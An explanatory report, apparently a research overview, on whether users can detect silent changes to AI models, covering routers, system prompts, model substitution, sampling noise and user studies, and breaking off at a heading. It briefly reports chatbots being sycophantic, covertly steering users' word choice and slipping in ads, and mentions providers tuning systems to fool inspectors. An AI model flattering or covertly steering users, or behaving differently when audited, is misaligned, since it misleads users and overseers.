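# Can ordinary users reliably detect that the underlying AI model has changed?

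## What can change behind an AI product, and what counts as detecting it?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using billions of numbers, called *weights*, that it learned in training. Most people use these models through a product like ChatGPT or Claude, which runs on a company's servers. The company can change what runs on those servers while keeping the product's name the same. If it doesn't announce the change, this is a *silent change*.

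Model changes can affect many people. ChatGPT alone has a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026). They also affect auditors and researchers, who identify the systems they test by name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue that once the system behind a name changes, nobody can work out later which system a finding was about. If users could reliably tell that something had changed, their reports would be an easy way to catch changes. Whether they can depends on the kind of change and on what counts as detection.

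### From the chat window to the answer

When a user sends a question to a chat app, the app adds other text before passing it to the model. This includes a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions from the company, along with earlier messages, stored memories about the user and any documents or search results the app has fetched. The company can change all of this without changing the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the system prompt in its Claude apps. These updates do not apply to its API, the interface through which programs send requests, so the same model can behave differently in the app and in a developer's software. For current models, Anthropic publishes the prompt it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions it uses in other chats. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a system prompt update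 on 22 January 2026 that made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A user who noticed the difference that week would have detected a real change in the product, but the entry gives no indication that the model's weights had changed.

Many services then pass the request through a *router*, a program that picks which of several models will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes one that chose between a fast model and a slower, more thorough one. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit wording such as a request to think hard. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over. OpenAI has since simplified the design for Plus and Pro subscribers, who now get both quick and deeper answers from one model, but fallbacks remain. On the $200 plan, ChatGPT switches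 to an older model when a subscriber uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* (December 2026). In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users of GPT-5.4 Thinking but did not offer it in the model menu.

Some names in that menu are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* help page warns that the model behind the "Instant" option can change as newer ones roll out.

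The request now reaches a copy of a model's weights, where a provider can make the deepest change by replacing the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a *quantized* copy (the same weights at lower numerical precision, which makes them cheaper to run), a model from a different family, or a variant with extra training. The obvious motive is to save money, but a provider may also reroute requests because the advertised model is overloaded. It can use a substitute for only a fraction of requests, so that most answers still come from the advertised model.

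A company can also retrain its own model and keep the name, as OpenAI did openly with GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. The name then covered two versions, because the new one went only to ordinary chat while ChatGPT's Work and Codex products kept the earlier one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Introduces Unlimited Text Chats for Free Users, Improved GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Models that reason before answering also have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much they reason. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered it for the Standard and Light levels of GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that users preferred faster replies. The same update accidentally lowered the Extended level, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. For those 25 days, people who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than it had previously provided.

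Some customers reach a model through a *relay*, a reseller that passes requests to a provider and returns the answers. A relay can intervene at most of these points by adding its own system prompt, dropping part of the conversation, lowering the reasoning effort or sending the request to a cheaper model. Companies that host other developers' models on their own machines can also alter the weights.

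### A different model or a different setting

A silent change is a *model substitution* if a different model, or an altered copy of the same one, answers. It is a *configuration change* if the weights stay the same but something around them differs, such as the system prompt, the reasoning effort or the handling of memory. The two can look identical from the chat window because either may lead to shorter or duller answers. A user who felt in late January 2026 that GPT-5.2's answers had become shallower may well have been right, but would have been wrong to conclude that OpenAI had swapped the model.

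A new routing rule counts as a configuration change because it doesn't alter any model's weights, but the same question may now go to a different model than it did the day before.

Users don't need to detect some switches because the app tells them. When safety checks block a request to Claude Fable 5, the app re-runs it on one of Anthropic's Opus models, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that gave it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Fable 5 also launched with a covert limit on its use for AI research, which Anthropic soon withdrew, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Release notes fall between announced and silent changes, because they inform only the users who read them.

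A silent change does not imply bad faith. Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine maintenance, safety fixes and capacity management as the normal case. They distinguish this from a provider deliberately tuning a new configuration to give the old answers to questions an inspector is likely to ask.

### Why one odd answer shows little

The last step before the user sees anything is a lottery. The model gives a score to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how far the draw strays from the favourite. For a token *i* with score *z* at temperature *T*, the probability is, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives it,

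$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has only two candidates for the first word of an answer, "Yes" with a score of 2 and "No" with a score of 1. It picks "Yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A user who asks the question twice at a temperature of 1 will get two different first words about four times in ten, even though the model hasn't changed.

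Answers to the same prompt vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should prevent this. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to how servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum. Batch size depends on the server's load, which the user cannot see. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* recounts the company's own test, in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

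*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found these rounding effects negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are affected more than others, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought and a less accurate result. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's accuracy on a fixed set of tasks changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. An afternoon of worse answers is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed.

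A model's characteristic behaviour is therefore the spread of answers it tends to give, and each answer is one draw from that spread. An odd reply is evidence of a change only if the old model would almost never have produced it. Otherwise, detecting a change requires comparing many answers from before and after it, using statistical procedures called two-sample tests.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

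*Signal detection theory* separates how well an observer can tell a signal from its absence and how ready that observer is to report one. In the summary that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives, the observer receives evidence of varying strength and reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Applied to silent changes, the *hit rate* (H) is the share of real changes that the observer reports as changes. The *false alarm rate* (F) is the share of cases without a change that the observer reports as changes too. Two quantities follow:

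$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *z*, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. *d′* measures *sensitivity*, and a value of zero means the person does no better than chance. *c* measures *response bias*, and is negative for people who tend to say "changed" and positive for people who tend not to. For an observer with no bias, a *d′* of 1 corresponds to 69% hits and 31% false alarms, and a *d′* of 2 to 84% hits and 16% false alarms.

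In a hypothetical test, 20 conversations come from a service before a change and 20 from after it. An observer who says "changed" all 40 times has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100%, and could have given the same answers without reading the conversations. The formula cannot take a rate of exactly 100%, because *z* is then infinite. A common remedy, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of how people judge whether they are talking to an AI, is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases. Both rates become 20.5/21, which gives a *c* of −1.98 and a d′ of 0, meaning the observer showed no ability to tell changed from unchanged conversations.

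A second observer catches 14 of the 20 changes and raises 4 false alarms. The hit rate is lower, but d′ with the same correction is 1.29, so this person can tell the difference some of the time. The correction can change d′ considerably. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), it lowered d′ from 5.50 to 3.41 for one AI model with a perfect hit rate.

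A test that counts only correct detections rewards people for being suspicious, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out about checking AI-assisted work. Public complaints have the same weakness. A user who says every month that the model has got worse will be right whenever the company does make it worse, and nobody counts the false alarms.

Even an observer who is sensitive to changes can be unreliable if changes are rare. If the model changes in 10 of 200 weeks, and the second observer still reports 70% of changes and raises a false alarm in 20% of the other weeks, that observer will make 7 correct reports and 38 false ones. Only about one report in six is then true. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a rule for setting the threshold for reporting a change, which rises with the odds against a change and with how bad a false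 alarm is relative to a miss. If there are 19 weeks without a change for each week with one, and false alarms and misses are equally bad, the observer should report a change only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely after a change as without one.

### Noticing, attributing and naming

People who say they have detected a new model may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the answers differ from before. A stronger claim is that a change of model caused the difference, which requires ruling out a new system prompt, a lower reasoning effort, an unusual question and chance. The strongest is that a particular model is now answering, which requires knowing how the candidate models write.

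Success at one detection task does not imply success at another. The user who sensed the drop in GPT-5.2's thinking time was right that something had changed, but would have been wrong to name a replacement model, because the model had not been replaced. Chance levels also differ between tasks. An accuracy of 40% is worse than chance when users must say whether anything changed and half the cases did, but far better than chance when they must pick one model out of ten. Software has a similar limitation. Ristea and Mavroudis note that methods built to tell one model from another typically fail to flag a service that has drifted while keeping the same name.

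### Who is doing the detecting

An auditor usually starts with a *reference sample*, a set of answers known to come from the genuine model, obtained by running the model privately or through a trusted provider. Cai and colleagues define the auditor's task as using this sample to decide whether the service's answers follow the same distribution as the genuine model's.

A developer with API access may have no such sample but can send one prompt hundreds of times with the same settings. Some providers also return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic did not return any.

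OpenAI's older interface also attaches a code to each answer that is supposed to identify the setup that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. They found between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, and no code appeared in more than 18.8% of a name's answers. OpenAI does not document precisely what the code covers, so a new code does not prove that the model has changed. A developer who treated every new code as a model change could therefore raise many false alarms.

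An ordinary user has only a chat window, without a reference sample or statistics, and compares today's answer with remembered answers, usually to other questions. Many users give little thought to which model they are using. ChatGPT's users largely ignored the menu for switching models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. Looking up the current model does not always help, because official sources can differ. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* for 7 October 2026 list GPT-6 Luna as the model for free users, while OpenAI's help page from early December lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

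## How often do people notice a change of model in controlled studies?

An ordinary user has to judge from memory, without a reference sample, whether the model has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested people in roughly that position. The model behind their online tool sometimes changed between tasks, and they asked participants each time whether it had. The tool searched for faces in old photographs, so the results don't carry over directly to chatbots. But unlike the chatbot studies below, the experiment provides both a hit rate and a false alarm rate for unannounced changes of model.

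### Two face-recognition models, switched at random

The tool imitated Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website where people try to identify people in portraits from the American Civil War. In each trial, participants saw a portrait and a ranked list of similar faces that a face-recognition model had retrieved from the site's database. They had to compare at least three of these faces with the portrait and decide whether any showed the same person.

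The researchers recruited 252 participants online, and each completed eight trials. For each trial, the software randomly picked one of two Microsoft models, one released in 2017 and the other in 2021. Nobody told participants which model they had. Each participant saw one portrait twice, once with each model, and every other portrait only once.

From the second trial on, participants rated how similar the current model seemed to the one in the previous trial, which gave 1,764 judgements of "same" or "different". They were right 48.87% of the time overall, 56.98% when the model had changed and 38.38% when it had not.

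Mohanty and colleagues describe participants as better at identifying changes than at noticing that the model had stayed the same. Signal detection theory suggests a less flattering reading, which is that participants simply tended to answer "different". The hit rate is 0.57 and the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Using the unrounded rates,

$$d' = z(0.5698) - z(0.6162) \approx 0.18 - 0.30 = -0.12$$

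and the response bias *c* is about −0.24, a mild readiness to say "changed".

The negative d′ means that participants reported a change slightly more often when there was none than when there was one. The two rates differ by less than five percentage points, which would be about two standard errors if the judgements were independent. They were not independent, because each person made seven, so the result is best read as sensitivity close to zero rather than below it.

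The published percentages also imply that the model changed in about 56% of the comparisons, so someone who always answered "different" would have scored about seven percentage points higher than the average participant.

In everyday use, changes are probably rarer than that. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has changed since a user last worked with it, and that the user is as good a judge as these participants. If the user reports a change, the probability that one occurred is

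$$P(\text{change} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.57}{0.10 \times 0.57 + 0.90 \times 0.62} \approx 0.09$$

If a user reports a change, the probability that the model has changed falls from 10% to about 9%. If the user says that nothing has changed, it rises to 11%. Someone who asked the user would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the model had changed.

### The cues people used

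The two models performed very differently. On the study's photographs, the newer one found 76% of the correct matches and the older one found 54%. The newer one also ranked correct matches much higher, with an average precision of 0.79 compared with 0.41 (a perfect ranking scores 1).

The number of results differed even more obviously, with the older model returning 378 faces per search on average and the newer one 20. The screen where participants made their judgement showed the number of results and the waiting time for both trials. For some participants, the researchers had also slowed one of the two models by 12 seconds.

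Neither the number of results nor the speed detectably affected whether people said "different". The number of results was an imperfect guide because it varied from portrait to portrait, but a participant who had reported a change whenever the list shrank from several hundred faces to a couple of dozen would probably have done much better than chance.

What people went by was how accurate the model had seemed. After each trial they rated its accuracy from −100 to 100, and the further apart two ratings were, the more likely they were to say that the model had changed. (The paper's methods section reads the same coefficient the opposite way, but this is the reading in its findings.)

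Perceived accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model has changed because it depends so much on the question. Each face that a participant judged to be a match raised the accuracy rating by about 24 points, and some portraits had no match in the database. A participant who saw an easy portrait and then a hard one could therefore think the model had got worse. A chatbot user who asks a simple question and then a difficult one could make the same mistake.

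Participants rated the newer model higher on average (33.6 versus 18.3) without knowing which was which. The test statistic in the paper implies that this gap is only about 0.27 standard deviations, which is very hard to notice in a single pair of trials but clear across the study's 2,016 searches.

People also scrolled through about 12 fewer results and spent about 17 seconds less on each search with the newer model. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to what they did. A company or researcher might therefore detect a change from many users' blind ratings, or from how long they spent on a task, even if those users could not report the change when asked.

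The design may have understated what people can do. Participants had only eight short trials, never learned whether they had been right, and did not improve. Mohanty and colleagues suggest that people could improve with longer use. They also acknowledge that showing participants their own accuracy ratings may have encouraged them to justify a verdict after the fact, and that they did not preregister the study.

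### Ten regular users with both models to hand

A second study looked at more experienced people. In April 2023, Civil War Photo Sleuth added the newer model to its live website next to the older one, with a button to switch between them. Ten active users kept diaries for two weeks while each investigated ten photographs.

These users knew there was a new model and which of the two they were using, so the diaries can't show how often people notice a change. They do show how people judge a difference they already know about. Seven of the ten users generally favoured the newer model. For individual photos, users preferred the newer model for 54, the older one for 27, and both together for 19. One user saw little difference between the models.

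Their explanations of how the models differed, which the researchers call folk theories, contradicted one another. One user thought the newer model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought the older one concentrated more on the face. Two suspected that the older model paid attention to soldiers' hats. One concluded that the newer model could read words written on the photographs. Two found the older model slower, although both models took the same time to return results, and one reasoned that it must be slower because it produced so many more faces.

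These were committed users who knew the tool well, and they still could not agree on what had changed.

### Experiments with chatbots

All of this evidence concerns image search. A chatbot's answers have a recognisable tone, and many people talk to the same one every day for months, which might make a change easier to notice. But a chat window shows nothing as obvious as a drop from 378 results to 20, and answers vary by chance even when the model stays the same. Studies would have to test which of these differences matters more.

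A direct test would covertly switch the model for a random half of a chatbot's users, then ask all users whether anything had changed. A search for such experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none. The closest studies changed something other than the model.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 participants read pairs of AI responses, picked the better one in each pair and explained their choice on a new page. In a fifth of the trials, that page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their selection. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four they were shown. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. This participant was then shown the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

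The swap came moments after the choice, so these participants had a much fresher memory than someone comparing today's chatbot with last month's. To notice it, they had to remember one particular text, whereas a regular user builds up an impression over many conversations. About 40% showed some form of awareness, and nine people who hadn't objected to any swap at the time described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

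In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played 12 rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to prefer certain synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". When the researchers later asked whether anything had seemed odd, only 15 people (3%) mentioned the word choices, and most of those attributed them to regional or personal style. Yet the participants had picked up the words. When they described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its preferred word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

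The chatbot kept the same habit throughout the game, so there was no change to notice. The result is still relevant because a new model can differ in its word choice, and hardly anyone noticed the chatbot's word choice even while it was affecting how they spoke.

People also miss advertising, which is more conspicuous than a preference for "mug". In an experiment described in AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots, two of which worked advertisements into their answers. Half of the participants who received sponsored and disclosed ads said they had not noticed any advertising language. A company could introduce ads like these through the system prompt, which would be a configuration change.

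*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compared an ordinary chatbot with a personalised one, each used by a separate group, and reported that participants could not tell which kind they had. The two groups gave almost the same average score for how excessively the chatbot agreed with them, 4.6 and 4.4 on a nine-point scale. People in both groups sensed that the chatbot's opinions had changed during the conversation, but they greatly underestimated how much.

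People probably miss such changes partly because they judge a chatbot mostly by its manner. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, argue that users get no signal of a shift in behaviour if the tone stays the same. In their study of 246 people, participants judged a chatbot's behaviour better when the screen also displayed measurements from inside the model. If they are right, users should notice a new conversational style more easily than, say, a decline in factual accuracy.

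Another difference is that participants in the chatbot studies did not know there was anything to look for, whereas Mohanty and colleagues asked about a change after every trial of the face-recognition experiment. People who aren't looking for changes miss most of them but probably raise few false alarms, while people who are asked repeatedly start to report changes that didn't happen. The hit rates of 3% and 9% in the chatbot studies and 57% in the face-recognition experiment therefore can't be treated as measures of the same ability.

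### Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold and robotic. OpenAI had announced the change, so users didn't need to detect it. But the dispute prompted two tests in which people compared the models without knowing which was which. Such blinding is necessary because what people hear about a model affects how they rate it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) found this effect with 162 participants.

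The first test was a public website by an anonymous developer. Visitors saw two answers to the same prompt, chose the one they liked better, and learned after 5, 10 or 20 rounds which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reported two weeks after the launch that a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5. These people chose to take the test and to publish their results, so they may not resemble ChatGPT's users in general.

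The site's design is more informative than its results. The developer told both models to give short, unformatted answers because otherwise "its too easy to see which one is which". If that is right, users who saw the models' usual answers side by side could have told them apart by layout alone. The site therefore removed one of the cues that ChatGPT's users had.

Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations to AI developers, ran a more careful test in which 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations on personal topics, such as venting or asking for sensitive advice. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both answered each prompt under the labels A and B, which the company shuffled every time. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties.

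The gap is too small to support Surge AI's claim of a clear preference for GPT-4o. If the evaluators had no preference and each conversation counted as an independent coin toss, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in eight. Still, the evaluators, who saw both models' answers to the same question, could describe differences between them in written comments. They described GPT-4o as warmer and more flattering and GPT-5 as more professional, and they marked GPT-4o down for sycophancy in 9% of conversations, compared with 2% for GPT-5.

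Neither test measured detection, however. If half of all users always preferred GPT-4o and the other half always preferred GPT-5, every user could tell the two apart, yet the overall vote would be 50–50, just as it would if nobody could see any difference. Only repeated choices by the same person can distinguish these cases, and many are needed because one in sixteen people voting at random in a five-round test would pick the same model every time.

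A consistent preference would still not show that the person could spot a switch. After a silent change, the user cannot see the old and new models' answers side by side, and deciding whether a single answer comes from the usual source is harder than choosing between two on one screen. Research on a related task, telling human writing from machine writing, is consistent with this. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, found that accuracy in Arabic and Russian was over 20 points lower when people judged one text at a time than when they saw a human text and a machine text together, although the kinds of text also differed.

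### Does practice help?

People may be able to learn to notice changes of model. The best evidence on this comes from the same related task, in which researchers have compared experienced and inexperienced readers.

People can differ greatly in how well they detect AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to sort articles into human-written and AI-generated. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also labeled 51.7% of the human ones as AI, a d′ of about 0.1, barely better than the face-recognition participants. The five who frequently used language models for writing caught 92.7% with about 4% false alarms, a d′ of roughly 3.2. Both groups were confident, at 4.0 and 4.4 on a five-point scale.

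The experts had received no training for the task, but they knew, for example, which words AI systems overuse, while the novices took any fancy word as a sign of AI writing. The researchers had looked for people like their first top scorer, so the study does not show that everyone who used AI heavily would become an expert.

Some of the experts' skill at spotting AI-written articles depended on which model had written them. One expert caught 96.7% of the articles by GPT-4o with no false alarms, but only 80% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a 30% false alarm rate. This person relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude. Another expert caught at least 86.7% of the AI articles in each earlier round, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model released during the study. The experts' average confidence also fell slightly with o1-pro. However, they were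 judging whether a human or an AI wrote each article, and were not asked whether the AI had changed.

A much larger study shows that the cues people use to recognize AI writing can fade as models change. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave over 3,800 people pairs of short answers to questions about a story, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Participants' d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart (0 is chance), was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5 when they had to pick out the machine's answer, and 1.10 and 0.27 when they had to pick out the person's.

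To test whether the differences had disappeared from the text or people were failing to use them, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%, so most of the information was still there. People had relied on length to identify GPT-4, because its answers were longer. With GPT-5, the difference in length had shrunk and punctuation had become a better clue, but people made only modest use of it. Software that recognises individual models by their style also uses features like these.

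Zhao and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more often did better in only one of four conditions, identifying answers written by GPT-5. Experts do not always do well either. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts judged counselling transcripts in which the therapist was either a human or an AI. They marked 57% to 60% of the AI transcripts as AI, but also 51% of the human ones, and they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. The 19 specialists whom Wang and colleagues tested in nine languages averaged 87.6% accuracy, but their accuracy was close to 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles.

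Finding out immediately whether a guess was right does seem to help. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested this with 254 Czech speakers, who read 17 pairs of texts and chose the human-written one in each. A random half saw the correct answer after every pair. They averaged 65.1% correct and improved as they went along. The others averaged 55.4%, little better than guessing, and did not improve.

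Feedback also made confidence a better guide to accuracy. People who got no feedback were least accurate when they felt most certain, and at the highest level of confidence they were wrong more often than right. They had started with mistaken ideas about how AI writes and had no feedback to correct them. With feedback, people were more accurate when they were highly confident.

Chatbot users are mostly in the second group's position. A provider that changes a model silently does not tell them afterwards which of their suspicions were correct, so even years of daily use may give them little of the practice that improved people's judgement in this experiment.

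## Why do people believe a model has changed when it has not?

In the face-recognition experiment, participants reported a change in 62% of the comparisons where the model had stayed the same. Chatbot users can make the same mistake for several reasons. Experiments have measured the effect of expectation, and a simple probability calculation shows how large the effect of chance could be. Users may also think a model has changed because they come to use it differently over time or hear from other users that it has got worse, but the evidence for these two explanations is much weaker.

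### Expecting a weaker model

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people in the UK to choose between two versions of a fictional AI model and then use the one they picked. One version was rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both ran on GPT-4o mini.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether an energy label would steer people towards the less powerful option. For 173 participants, the screen also showed an energy grade of F for the five-star version and B for the three-star one. Of these, 105 chose five stars and 68 chose three. Without the grades, fewer than 5% chose three stars, so the researchers compared people's experiences only within the group of 173.

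Those who had picked the "weaker" version were less satisfied (a median of 5.33 versus 6.00, r = 0.26) and rated its quality lower (5.00 versus 5.33, r = 0.27). Based on the test statistics, if one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the five-star version would be more satisfied about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. If the label made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

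However, participants chose their own version, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the label from differences between the people who chose each option. People who give up two stars to save energy may be less enthusiastic about AI and might have given any chatbot a lower rating.

Morabito and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning labels at random. Each of their 162 participants used a GPT or Claude model after reading a page that oversold it, undersold it, or described it accurately. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Before using the model, people rated the intelligence of an oversold model at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and that of an undersold one at 4.79. After three tasks, a smaller gap remained.

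The oversold group came away with the better impression even though it was using weaker models on average. The quality of people's work depended on the real model, not the label, but it barely predicted how their impressions changed. Whether the model had met their expectations was a much better predictor. There was also no sign that frequent chatbot users were less susceptible to the label.

A user who reads that a company has quietly downgraded its model is in a similar position to someone told that a model is worse than it is, and may judge the same answers more harshly. Neither experiment asked people whether the model had changed, but it is reasonable to infer that lower ratings can lead people to believe it has, since participants in the face-recognition experiment relied on how accurate the model had seemed.

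### Earlier experiments with sham AI

Klesel and Messer call their result a placebo effect, by analogy with patients who feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient. They drew on a 2022 study by Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, in which people were given scrambled words to solve. The researchers told one group that an AI would adjust the difficulty according to their errors, another that an AI would read their stress levels through a webcam, and a third that nothing would adjust the difficulty. In fact there was no AI, and everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

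Among the 255 people in the analysis, those who believed in the error-based system rated their performance higher than the third group did, both in advance and afterwards. The webcam story had no statistically significant effect on either rating. Neither group solved more puzzles than the third.

The researchers also asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that the puzzles had adapted well. The order of the puzzles was random, but average agreement was 4.30 in the error-based group and 4.00 in the webcam group, compared with 3.54 among people who expected no adaptation. The webcam group was also more likely than the others to believe that the puzzles had responded to their stress. Kosch and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as a possible reason. People may take an easy puzzle straight after a mistake as proof that the system is adapting and not notice easy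 puzzles at other times.

In a second experiment, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the sham webcam system and 40 without it. They rated their performance 4.31 out of 7 with the system and 2.93 without it, averaged over ratings from before and after the puzzles. They solved about 61% of the puzzles either way.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) then tried to produce the opposite effect. They tested 66 people on identifying letters that flashed on a screen, and told about half of them that an AI would worsen their performance and raise their stress. These people still expected to do better with the AI, as did those who had read a positive description. In an online follow-up, all 90 people read the negative description. Those who had to prove they understood it no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to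 be faster.

A bad description therefore doesn't always lower people's expectations. But Kloft and colleagues compared an AI with no AI, and many participants seemed to assume that any AI would help. Morabito and colleagues told people how their model compared with others in the same family, which is closer to the situation of a user who suspects a company has switched to a cheaper model.

### Bad luck

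Suppose a model fails 10% of tasks and each user gives it ten tasks a week. The average user sees one failure a week, but some see more by chance. If failures are independent, the probability of seeing three or more is

$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k \, 0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.07$$

With a million users, 70,000 will see the model fail at least three times as often as usual in a week when nothing has changed. The next week, it will mostly be different people. Over ten weeks, 52% of users will have at least one week this bad, and over a year 98% will.

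Good luck can mislead people too. About 35% of users will see no failures in their first ten tasks, and 65% of those users will see at least one in the next ten. To them, the model will seem to have got worse soon after they started using it.

A bad week is some evidence of a real decline, but not much. If a downgrade doubled the failure rate to 20%, the share of users with three or more failures would rise from 7% to 32%. Suppose such a downgrade is in effect in one week out of 20. For a user who has just had three or more failures, the probability that the model is worse is then

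$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.32}{0.05 \times 0.32 + 0.95 \times 0.07} \approx 0.19$$

About four out of five users who blamed a downgrade after such a week would be wrong.

These figures are illustrative and based on an assumed failure rate of 10%. Treating failures as independent probably makes bad weeks look rarer than they are. People often give a model several similar tasks in a row, so if it fails one, it is more likely to fail the next. This clustering makes bad weeks more common even when the average failure rate is the same.

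### Changes in how people use the model

In mid-2023, users complained for weeks that GPT-4 had become "lazier" and "dumber", Business Insider reported. Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product, replied that the company had not made it dumber. His "current hypothesis" was that people who use a model more heavily start to notice problems they had missed.

Heavier use could lead people to believe a model has changed even if its failure rate stayed the same. With a 10% failure rate, someone who goes from ten tasks a week to fifty will see five failures a week instead of one, on average. A person who remembers the failures but doesn't count the tasks could easily conclude that the model has declined.

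Users can also give the model harder tasks over time. Suppose a model fails 5% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If 10% of a new user's tasks are hard, the overall failure rate is 7.5%. If the user comes to trust the model and raises that share to 40%, the failure rate doubles to 15%. Long conversations might have a similar effect, because the model also receives the earlier messages, so a request made after weeks in the same chat is a different task from the same request made on the first day.

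A third possibility is that the novelty wears off. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, thought this was more likely than a real decline to explain the complaints about GPT-4. But he also criticised OpenAI for its lack of release notes, which left developers to build on a system that changed without documentation.

Welinder and Willison offered opinions without presenting data on how people's use had changed. Welinder also didn't mention that OpenAI had introduced a new version of GPT-4 the month before, which DailyAI noted a week later when the company discussed that version in a blog post. Heavier use may have caused some of the complaints, but some users were judging a model that had changed.

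The best measurements of novelty come from single sessions. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, even people who had read an accurate description of their model thought slightly less of it after using it. In the first puzzle experiment by Kosch and colleagues, people's average rating of their own performance fell from 4.12 beforehand to 2.93 afterwards, and the drop was similar in all three groups. Experience can therefore fall short of expectations within an hour. These experiments were too short to show whether impressions of an unchanged chatbot keep falling over months.

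Giving a model the same tasks repeatedly can rule out changes in the user. Aider's *Sonnet seems as good as ever* (2024) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a code-editing test had been stable since the model's launch. This is evidence against a large decline in that kind of coding, but the test would not detect a change limited to Anthropic's chat app or to other kinds of work.

### The "winter break" theory

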